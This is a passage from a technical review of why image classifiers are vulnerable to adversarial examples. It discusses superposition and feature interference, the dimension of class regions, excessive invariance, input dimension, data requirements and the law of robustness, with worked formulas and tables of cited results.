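which is more than the reading of a feature with the value 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier failed because small shifts added up in the same way. Superposition offers a reason for a network to have so many small, unwanted weights. But an attacker changes pixels, not features, so the attack works only if small pixel changes can move many features at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the errors build up, with each layer's unwanted activations becoming inputs to the next.

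### Four classes in two dimensions

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ be the evidence for four classes, and let the correct class be the one with the most evidence. A network with two dimensions can store classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one dimension, and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the other:

h = (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄).

The four class scores are then x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂. A network with four dimensions can use x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ as the scores.

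| Input | Correct class | Scores from two dimensions | Scores from four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.50, 0, 0) | 1 | **0.60**, 0.50, −0.60, −0.50 | **0.60**, 0.50, 0, 0 |
| (0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0) | 1 | 0.52, **0.54**, −0.52, −0.54 | **0.56**, 0.54, 0.04, 0 |

The second input differs from the first by at most 0.04 in any value. Subtracting 0.04 from x₁ and adding 0.04 to x₂ would still leave class 1 ahead by 0.02. The attack succeeds because it also adds 0.04 to x₃. This lowers the score for class 1 because classes 1 and 3 share a dimension, even though evidence for class 3 should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2.

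With four dimensions, the network has no adversarial examples, because the attacker can get the answer "class 2" only by making x₂ larger than x₁, which makes class 2 correct.

Without an attacker, the two-dimensional network can make a mistake only when an input contains some evidence for both classes in an opposite pair. If each value is non-zero 5% of the time, independently of the others, this happens for about 0.5% of inputs, so a test on ordinary data would barely reveal the problem.

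### Testing the link in toy models

The idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of sparse features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

When they gave a two-dimensional network five features that were rarely zero, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs, as in the example above. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

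Without superposition, the weights from all the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) for some small ε, and an attacker can exploit every ε. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

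They also noted that more data might not help, since the best solution for unlimited sparse data still uses superposition. This differs from Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation of lost accuracy, in which the drop in accuracy shrinks with more data. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without it.

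Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for a marked dip in vulnerability when the features settled into opposite pairs. They then trained the same kind of model adversarially. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In the pair of models they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference on average as the adversarially trained one.

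Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the first experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. The second isolates it better because it compares models trained on equally sparse data. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so robustness probably depends on the arrangement of the overlaps between features as well as the amount of overlap.

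*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* repeated the second experiment and found that adversarial training made the models drop features entirely. In one version, the data had 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attack budget was roughly 1. Still, it shows that hardening could narrow a model by making it represent fewer features.

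### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so Gorton and Lewis measured its superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's output from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which may be non-zero at a time. Researchers treat these numbers as estimates of the layer's features. A layer with more superposition should be harder to rebuild, because more features are active at once and are harder to tell apart.

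Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained at different L2 budgets. Autoencoders allowed the same number of non-zero entries reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. But adversarial training might make a network ignore fine detail, which could make its activations easier to reconstruct even if its features overlap just as much. Shi and colleagues also consider the link to interference limited, because nobody has tested for such alternatives.

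Attacks also activated more of the estimated features, with the average number in the network's last stage rising from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under projected gradient descent. This increase would be expected if attacks exploit interference, but an autoencoder might also need more features to describe any unusual input. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have helped to separate the two explanations.

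Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with another autoencoder measure. They calculated an effective number of features from how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the autoencoder's entries, so rarely used entries count for little. Adversarial training did not always reduce this number, as it should if robustness required less superposition. The number rose in two-class tasks, to as much as twice its original value, but often fell in ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost effective features in every task, whereas those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers.

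This contradicts the prediction that robust networks always represent fewer features. It is weaker evidence against interference as a cause of vulnerability, because a wide layer may have room for extra features without overlap. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is better for comparing networks than for counting features.

### Forcing classes through a bottleneck

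In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) avoided autoencoders by studying a classifier's final layer. Each class in that layer has a known direction, the list of weights that produces its score, so the overlaps between class directions can be calculated.

The artificial task is a larger version of the four-class example. Each input contains one or more sparse pieces of evidence for each of k classes. The correct class is the one with the largest total, so the experimenters can recompute it after an attack. Linear networks compress the input to m dimensions and compute the class scores from them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy.

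Let E be the matrix that compresses the input, so that h = Ex, and let w_s and w_t be the directions of the original class and the attacker's target. A perturbation δ changes the target's lead by (w_t − w_s) · Eδ. For a fixed L2 size, the most damaging perturbation is therefore proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the four-class example, this gives (−1, +1, +1, −1). The attack in that example followed this pattern except at x₄, which was already zero. Without superposition, the result would be (−1, +1, 0, 0), which leaves the unrelated classes unchanged.

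Projected gradient descent found perturbations very close to this formula. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. This agreement is to be expected from a gradient attack on any linear network, whether or not the features overlap, because the formula is just the input gradient of the target's lead. A more informative check was to force one class's direction to lie at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's evidence unchanged.

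Stevinson and colleagues also removed the compression by setting m equal to k. No attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts at any budget tested. In this task an uncompressed network can compute the correct rule exactly, and a classifier that always agrees with that rule cannot have adversarial examples. The result shows that compression caused the errors here, but an uncompressed image classifier would not necessarily be safe, since no network computes the correct rule for photographs exactly.

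They then added classes while holding the number of dimensions fixed, which the class-count experiments on ordinary networks had not done. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

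(The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% probably because robust accuracy also counts inputs that the network got wrong beforehand, or whose correct class the attack changed.)

Robust accuracy falls steeply along each row, but overlap may not explain the whole decline, because adding classes also adds wrong answers to choose from. Comparing the two rows suggests that crowding matters more than the number of classes. A network with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1% robust accuracy, while one with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2%, even though it had more wrong answers available.

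### Why attacks would transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer between networks because different networks learn the same fragile features. On the interference account, the networks must also arrange those features in similar ways. An attack exploits particular overlaps between features, and the same changes may cancel instead of adding up in a network with different overlaps.

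Only the angles between directions matter, not the directions themselves. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, with E′ = QE and w′ = Qw for a rotation Q, the most damaging perturbation is

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The two networks therefore have the same best attack.

Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the data determine how similar the arrangements are across networks. Features that are often active together interfere most, so training tends to place them where that interference is small. If no features occur together more than others, training doesn't favour any one arrangement, and networks that start from different random weights end up with different ones.

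One experiment compared pairs of networks trained on three kinds of data. When the classes' evidence was independent, 5% of attacks transferred from one network to the other. When each class's evidence tended to appear with that of one partner class, 33% transferred. When all the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to appear together, 98% transferred. The similarity between the two networks' arrangements of concepts rose in the same order.

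In all three cases the networks had learned the same classes, so sharing features was not enough for transfer. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, since networks trained on the same photographs could share both features and arrangements. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did develop similar arrangements, for example with cats closer to dogs.

The similarity may not hold in better models. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%. The classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run. If arrangements at the final layer govern transfer, attacks should transfer less well between such networks. A fair test would need separately pretrained networks, because copies of one pretrained network have much else in common.

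### Attack structure and attack success in image classifiers

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and process them together. They inserted a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated two numbers for every class c:

- w_c · (w_t − w_s), the change in the class's score if the internal vector moved straight from the original class towards the target
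- g_c · δ, where g_c is the input gradient of the class's score, which estimates how much the pixel changes actually moved that score.

They then correlated the two lists, leaving out the original and target classes, which would have agreed automatically. A high correlation means the overlaps predict an attack's side effects. For example, one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

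The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average size of the cosine between two class directions.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Overlap | Correlation | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
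| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the layer widened. It also fell on CIFAR-100, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 dimensions.

Geometry alone explains part of this trend. The second number for each class is approximately w_c multiplied by the movement of the internal vector, and with only two dimensions, that vector has few directions to move in. If ten class directions were evenly spaced around a circle, a movement in a random direction that favoured the target over the original class would give an average correlation of roughly 0.6. The measured 0.89 is well above that, so overlap seems to shape the attacks, but less than the raw figures suggest.

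The change in attacks probably doesn't just reflect a worse classifier, although the tightest bottleneck also reduced standard accuracy by more than 30 points. In experiments with ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.5% with two dimensions and 97.2% with ten, yet the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

The robust accuracies are harder to reconcile with interference as the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the overlap by four fifths, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. As a share of standard accuracy, it fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on corrupted images rose with standard accuracy while robust accuracy stayed low, and they conclude that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. Overlap at the final layer affected which scores an attack moved, but removing most of it did little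 to stop attacks from succeeding.

Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, can make a network behave as if it had a narrow layer, because it tends to concentrate the network's activity in fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. However, this experiment also measured the structure of attacks, not how often they succeed.

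Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s was vulnerable without it, since that model computes one score directly from the pixels and has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may be interference in a network with very narrow layers and something else in other networks.

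### Breadth, width and what to expect from wider networks

The superposition account links vulnerability to breadth more directly than the linear and non-robust-feature accounts do, because it centres on the ratio of features to dimensions, which each new class or concept can raise.

The lower bound on overlap gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Shi and colleagues show that the squared overlaps of d features in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, or (d − m)/m per feature on average. If an attacker could change the features directly within an L2 budget, the typical shift in a reading would be at least

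√( 1 + (d − m)/m ) = √(d/m)

times what it would be without overlap. For 1,000 features in 512 dimensions, that is 1.4 times. With 1,000 or more dimensions, the overlap could disappear and the factor could fall to 1.

If this account is right, widening a network should make it more robust, as long as it still represents the same features. If the number of features doubles along with the number of dimensions, the factor stays at 1.4. This could happen, because Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions of their toy models doubled the number of features learned when many more were available. Width should therefore help only once a network has run out of useful features to add. A classifier with a fixed list of classes might reach that point at its final layer. Language models still have many rare but useful concepts to learn, and Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to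 persist in them as they grow.

The account favours the weak form of the claim about breadth. A broad model of limited width must either represent some features with overlap or drop some of them, but the argument does not rule out a sufficiently wide model being both broad and robust.

Mao and colleagues' multitask results fit this account less well. A second task should add features and so increase interference in a model of fixed width, yet adding one usually improved robustness. The results could still fit if the two tasks mostly used the same features, but nobody measured whether they did.

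The CIFAR-10 bottleneck experiment comes closest to testing the width prediction on photographs, and the gain in robustness was very small. But it widened only the last layer before the class scores, so features may still have overlapped in earlier layers, where an attacker could exploit the overlap just as well. A better test would widen every layer, keep the classes and data the same, and check that the overlaps had shrunk.

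## How much of the input space a network assigns to each class

Another explanation of adversarial examples, besides superposition inside the network, is how a classifier divides the space of possible inputs among its classes. For CIFAR-10, each image is a point in this space with 3,072 coordinates. If the "cat" region extends into almost every part of the space, a small change to a picture of a truck may be enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat.

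### Measuring a class region

In March 2026, three researchers tried to measure how far such regions extend. For each network and class, they collected images as follows:

1. Start from random noise, with every pixel value chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the network's probability for the class, keeping all values between 0 and 1.
3. Stop as soon as the probability passes 90%, and keep the image.

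They then estimated the dimension of each collection in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the images vary, but gives little weight to directions with little variation. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the collection's principal axes, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten equal variances give 10, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses local distances instead. It divides each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a number t with probability t^(−d). The second neighbour is therefore more than 10% farther away than the first for 83% of points in two dimensions, but for only 15% in twenty. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios. It is too low for high-dimensional sets unless the sample is very large, so the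 large values in the table are lower bounds.

| Collection | Dimensions available | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 24 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | – |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
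| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers collected images whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the vector of a prompt. The results for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters were statistically indistinguishable. The images for both prompts look like noise to a person.

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The researchers therefore inferred that networks confidently assign exponentially many images to a class that people would not.

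### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, they modelled a class region as a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid somewhere in a D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the region is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + ( max{0, √(d/6) − R} )²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term covers the other directions, and it vanishes if the ellipsoid is large enough.

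With D = 3,072 and a large ellipsoid, a random image is a distance of about 22.6 from a region of 10 dimensions, 21.7 from one of 250, and 1.4 from one of 3,060. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves an image a distance of 1.7. In this model, an attacker starting from a typical random image could therefore reach the region of 3,060 dimensions, but not the other two.

Under the model, networks with lower-dimensional regions should be more robust, and random images should lie farther from those regions. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The average squared distance from random images was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some images from the horse, dog and deer regions (participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80) looked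 like those animals.

The argument also has a gap, which the distances make clear. An attack at 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, while the most robust networks' regions lie hundreds of units from random noise and, the researchers found, only slightly closer to natural images. Yet these networks still misclassify more than a quarter of test images under attack. An attacker only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, not reach 90% confidence, so the size of the confident regions may be a poor guide to the failures that remain.

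### What the estimates leave open

The standard network's participation ratio depends heavily on where the search begins. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio varies with the number of samples. For N images of pure noise in D dimensions it is about D/(1 + D/N), so a million noise images of CIFAR-10 size give about 3,063, almost exactly the standard network's figure. A small change to a noise image is enough to make such a network classify it confidently as a cat, so the collected images are still mostly the noise they started as.

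An informal check started instead from plain-coloured images and gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. A plain colour has three values, so the participation ratio again matches the dimension of the starting points.

The high participation ratio confirms that almost any noise image has an accepted image close to it, but it does not measure the volume that accepted images occupy. A set of 6,144 isolated images, two on opposite sides of the centre along each of the 3,072 axes, would have a participation ratio of 3,072 and zero volume.

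The comparison with people is also uneven because it counts everything a network accepts but only natural photographs for people. People also accept a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, and the noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a related point: a robust classifier must be right everywhere within the perturbation budget of the natural images, and this region has the full dimension of the space even if the images themselves occupy very few dimensions. So, strictly speaking, an ideal class region has 3,072 dimensions.

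Faint noise can raise the nearest-neighbour estimate much more than it raises the participation ratio. Suppose photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each pixel value. Random changes of up to 8/255 add so little variance that the ratio rises only to 10.1. However, two noisy copies of one photograph are about 1.4 apart, whereas two different photographs are typically about 20 apart. If the collection holds several noisy copies of each photograph, every image's nearest neighbours are copies of the same photograph, so the nearest-neighbour estimate reflects the dimension of the noise.

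Strong noise also raises the participation ratio. If random 0s and 1s replace the outer half of each picture while the cat in the middle varies as before, the ratio is about 226. Many people would still recognise the cat, so the most robust networks, at about 250, may be much closer to human perception than the comparison with natural photographs suggests.

The CLIP figures also depend on a cosine threshold of 0.6, which excludes typical photographs of bedrooms. Ordinary photographs have a cosine of only about 0.3 with a vague matching prompt, and white noise has about 0.25. The region therefore does not represent what CLIP would normally classify as a bedroom. The equal result for random letters suggests that the figure reflects the search, or the general behaviour of CLIP's image encoder, more than anything CLIP has learned about bedrooms. The results do not link dimension to breadth either,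 since a standard network with only ten classes also fills nearly all the available dimensions.

High dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile, because it does not determine how far a photograph is from another class. For example, a classifier could separate bright images from dark ones by checking whether the average pixel value exceeds 0.5. Each class would fill half the input space and have all 3,072 dimensions. Random noise averages very close to 0.5, so a search from noise would find both regions nearby, as it does for a fragile network. But to change the class of a photograph with an average of 0.7, an attacker must lower the average by 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. The example does not refute the idea that a mismatch with human perception causes vulnerability, because people would draw the same boundary.

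The correlation across the 18 networks could also arise because low dimension is a by-product of robustness. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, so the search must alter the noise more before it reaches 90% confidence. Less of the noise then remains in the final image, which probably lowers the participation ratio. A network can also be considerably robust without low dimension. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

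A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions and check whether they become more robust. A positive result would strengthen the case for training networks to match human perception. Hardened versions of CLIP would also make a useful comparison, although hardening reduces their zero-shot accuracy.

Searches that start from real images instead of noise also give a high figure. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, an overlapping group, took random flat slices of the input space through training images from classes other than the target. They searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class with at least 50% probability. Two flat surfaces generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If d* is the smallest slice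 dimension at which the search reliably succeeds, the region assigned to the target class therefore has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − d*. This was over 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

In these experiments, however, better networks generally had higher-dimensional regions. Fort and colleagues found that the dimension rose with network width, the amount of training data, and robustness to noise and other corruptions. The one exception was averaging the outputs of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. These results don't directly contradict the 2026 correlation, because robustness to corruptions is different from robustness to attacks, but they do make low dimension a doubtful goal in itself.

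### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also fail by giving the same answer when the true class changes. Some insensitivity is unavoidable. For example, a CIFAR-10 network turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores, so holding the scores fixed imposes only ten conditions. A typical image therefore lies in a set of about 3,062 dimensions on which the scores stay exactly the same. This insensitivity is harmless only if the true class also stays the same throughout that set.

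Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that images with very different content can receive the same class probabilities. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image into 1,000 class scores and a long list of leftover numbers, which together contain all the information in the image. They combined the scores of one image with the leftover numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, similar to that of common designs, and an approximate version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152, so reversibility was not the cause.

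Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards scores that predict the label but does not reward using all the relevant evidence. To test this, they added a pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on these images but misclassified 73.8% of images without the pixel. The reversible network misclassified 57.1% without the pixel, and 34.7% when they also trained it to keep class information out of the leftover numbers.

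*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a search that moves at right angles to the input gradient, so that the network's confidence hardly changes. The search found continuous paths of nearly constant confidence between images that a person would consider completely different.

Training for robustness can make the problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits, within an L-infinity budget of 0.4, so that people would read them as different digits. One network had a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of test images, no change within that budget could alter the network's original label. The network's labels matched people's for only 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

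The certificate was mathematically correct, but changes within the budget could alter an image's true class. The risk should be smaller on CIFAR-10, where the usual budget of 8/255 is far below 0.4. Still, Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers hardened against changes of less than 0.1 were more prone to this failure than undefended ones.

Reducing a classifier's sensitivity does not stop it from ignoring some changes to its input, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains using a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value is the most it stretches any direction, which limits how sensitive the classifier can be. If the smallest singular value is zero, the classifier ignores some direction entirely. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 1 and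 another by 0 is never very sensitive, but it misses every change in the second direction.

### Image size as a cause

The number of input dimensions may contribute to vulnerability whatever the shape of the class regions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound for one artificial high-dimensional dataset that links the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. They suggested that the geometry of the data causes adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, attributed the effect to the networks. They objected that such geometric arguments need data that spread out evenly over many dimensions, which photographs do not, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

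Their argument refines Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, in which the largest shift in a score is the budget times the average weight size times the number of inputs. Engineers usually start training with weights of a typical size of 1/√d for d inputs, which keeps the signal equally strong from layer to layer. The largest shift is then proportional to

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the input gradients of many common network designs follow this pattern before training.

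An attack's success also depends on how many input dimensions the attacker can change. In *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, Godfrey (2023) restricted attacks to k of the D input dimensions. Success increased with ε(k/D)^(1/q), where ε is the perturbation budget and q is 1 for L-infinity attacks and 2 for L2 attacks. An attacker who can change only a quarter of the dimensions would therefore need about four times the L-infinity budget, or twice the L2 budget, to succeed as often as one who can change them all.

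Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the effect of image size survives training by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side. In theory, the sum of the gradient's absolute values grows in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, so it should be eight times as large for the largest images, which had 64 times as many inputs. After ordinary training, the sum did grow at this rate. The networks became more vulnerable, while their standard accuracy was the same at every size. Copying pixels adds no classes, tasks or conditions, so vulnerability increased with no change in breadth.

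However, stronger adversarial training reduced the increase with image size and eventually removed it. Standard accuracy hardly changed at first, but began to fall as the increase neared zero. On real photographs in 12 classes, adversarial training also balanced accuracy and robustness better at 256 pixels per side than on shrunken versions of the same pictures.

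## How data, model size and gradient descent limit robustness

A trained classifier can be fragile even when a robust one exists for the same task. There may be too little training data to identify the robust solution, or the network may have too few parameters to represent it. Gradient descent may also find a fragile solution even when the data and network are sufficient for a robust one. More data and computing power can help with the first two problems, but they do not necessarily change which solution gradient descent finds.

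### Robust learning can need far more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Yang and colleagues later measured this kind of gap too. To investigate whether robust learning simply needs more examples, Schmidt and colleagues studied a task simple enough that they could calculate how many it requires.

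In this task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is the d-dimensional vector y · θ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every position. The learner does not know θ, which has Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

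Robust learning takes more examples. For an L-infinity budget ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the learner can reach 99% robust accuracy by averaging about

ε²√d

examples, up to a constant. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that when σ is of order d^(1/4), no learning algorithm can do much better than 50% robust accuracy with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer also gets 50%.

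Suppose d = 3,072, σ = 4, and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. The weights learned from one example consist of θ plus noise four times as large. On new inputs, the noise mostly averages out over the 3,072 positions, and standard accuracy is about 99.96%. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which the noise does not cancel. This shift is about 5,050, while the correct class leads by only 3,072 on average, so robust accuracy is 1.5%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and raises robust accuracy to 74%. With 16 examples it is above 99.9%. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this task, unlike in the one that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

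The proof of the lower limit applies to any learner because it depends only on what can be inferred about θ from the examples. Let z be the best estimate of θ from the training data. The attacker subtracts z from every positive input and adds z to every negative one. Given only the training data, the attacked inputs of both classes have the same distribution, so no classifier trained on that data can separate them. More data make the entries of z larger, and this attack becomes impossible once some of them exceed the budget. Until then, the same perturbation defeats every learning method. Attacks can therefore transfer between models just because the models learned from too few examples.

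The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a variant of the task, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because the rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and networks needed far fewer of them to become robust when Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose images are not close to binary.

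They also trained networks on random subsets of three real datasets. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. A shortage of data therefore plausibly limits robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. The gains that Raghunathan and colleagues got from 500,000 extra images are consistent with this.

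The rate ε²√d depends on the number of input dimensions, and the task has only two classes. A dataset of fixed size might become too small sooner if it had to include more classes, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a similar limit for model size. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training points in d dimensions with an error below the noise level, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of L2 distance, is then at least of order

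√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a multiplier that depends on the noise level and on how far the training error falls below it. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so for a model with ten million parameters the expression is √15.36, or about 3.9. Reducing it to 1 takes about 154 million parameters. Fitting the points without requiring smoothness takes only about n parameters, so requiring smoothness multiplies the number needed by d.

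The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere. Suppose the labels are random values of +1 and −1:

1. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't easily output +1 on many points and −1 on many others. The chance that one fixed function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
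2. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors.
3. The chance that any of them fits the labels is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

The limit is nearly tight, because a model can store every training point and place a smooth bump on each, which takes n(d + 1) numbers and keeps the Lipschitz constant bounded. Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one does not avoid the limit. Stopping training before the model memorises noise could, because the limit applies only to models whose error is below the noise level.

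Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption and proves a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded space. For the CIFAR-10 example, the weaker bound is 0.07, compared with 3.9 under isoperimetry, and it equals 1 at 50,000 parameters. So the minimum size for a smooth fit could be from 50,000 to 154 million parameters, depending on the data's distribution. Both results are lower bounds, so neither shows that a model of the minimum size would be robust.

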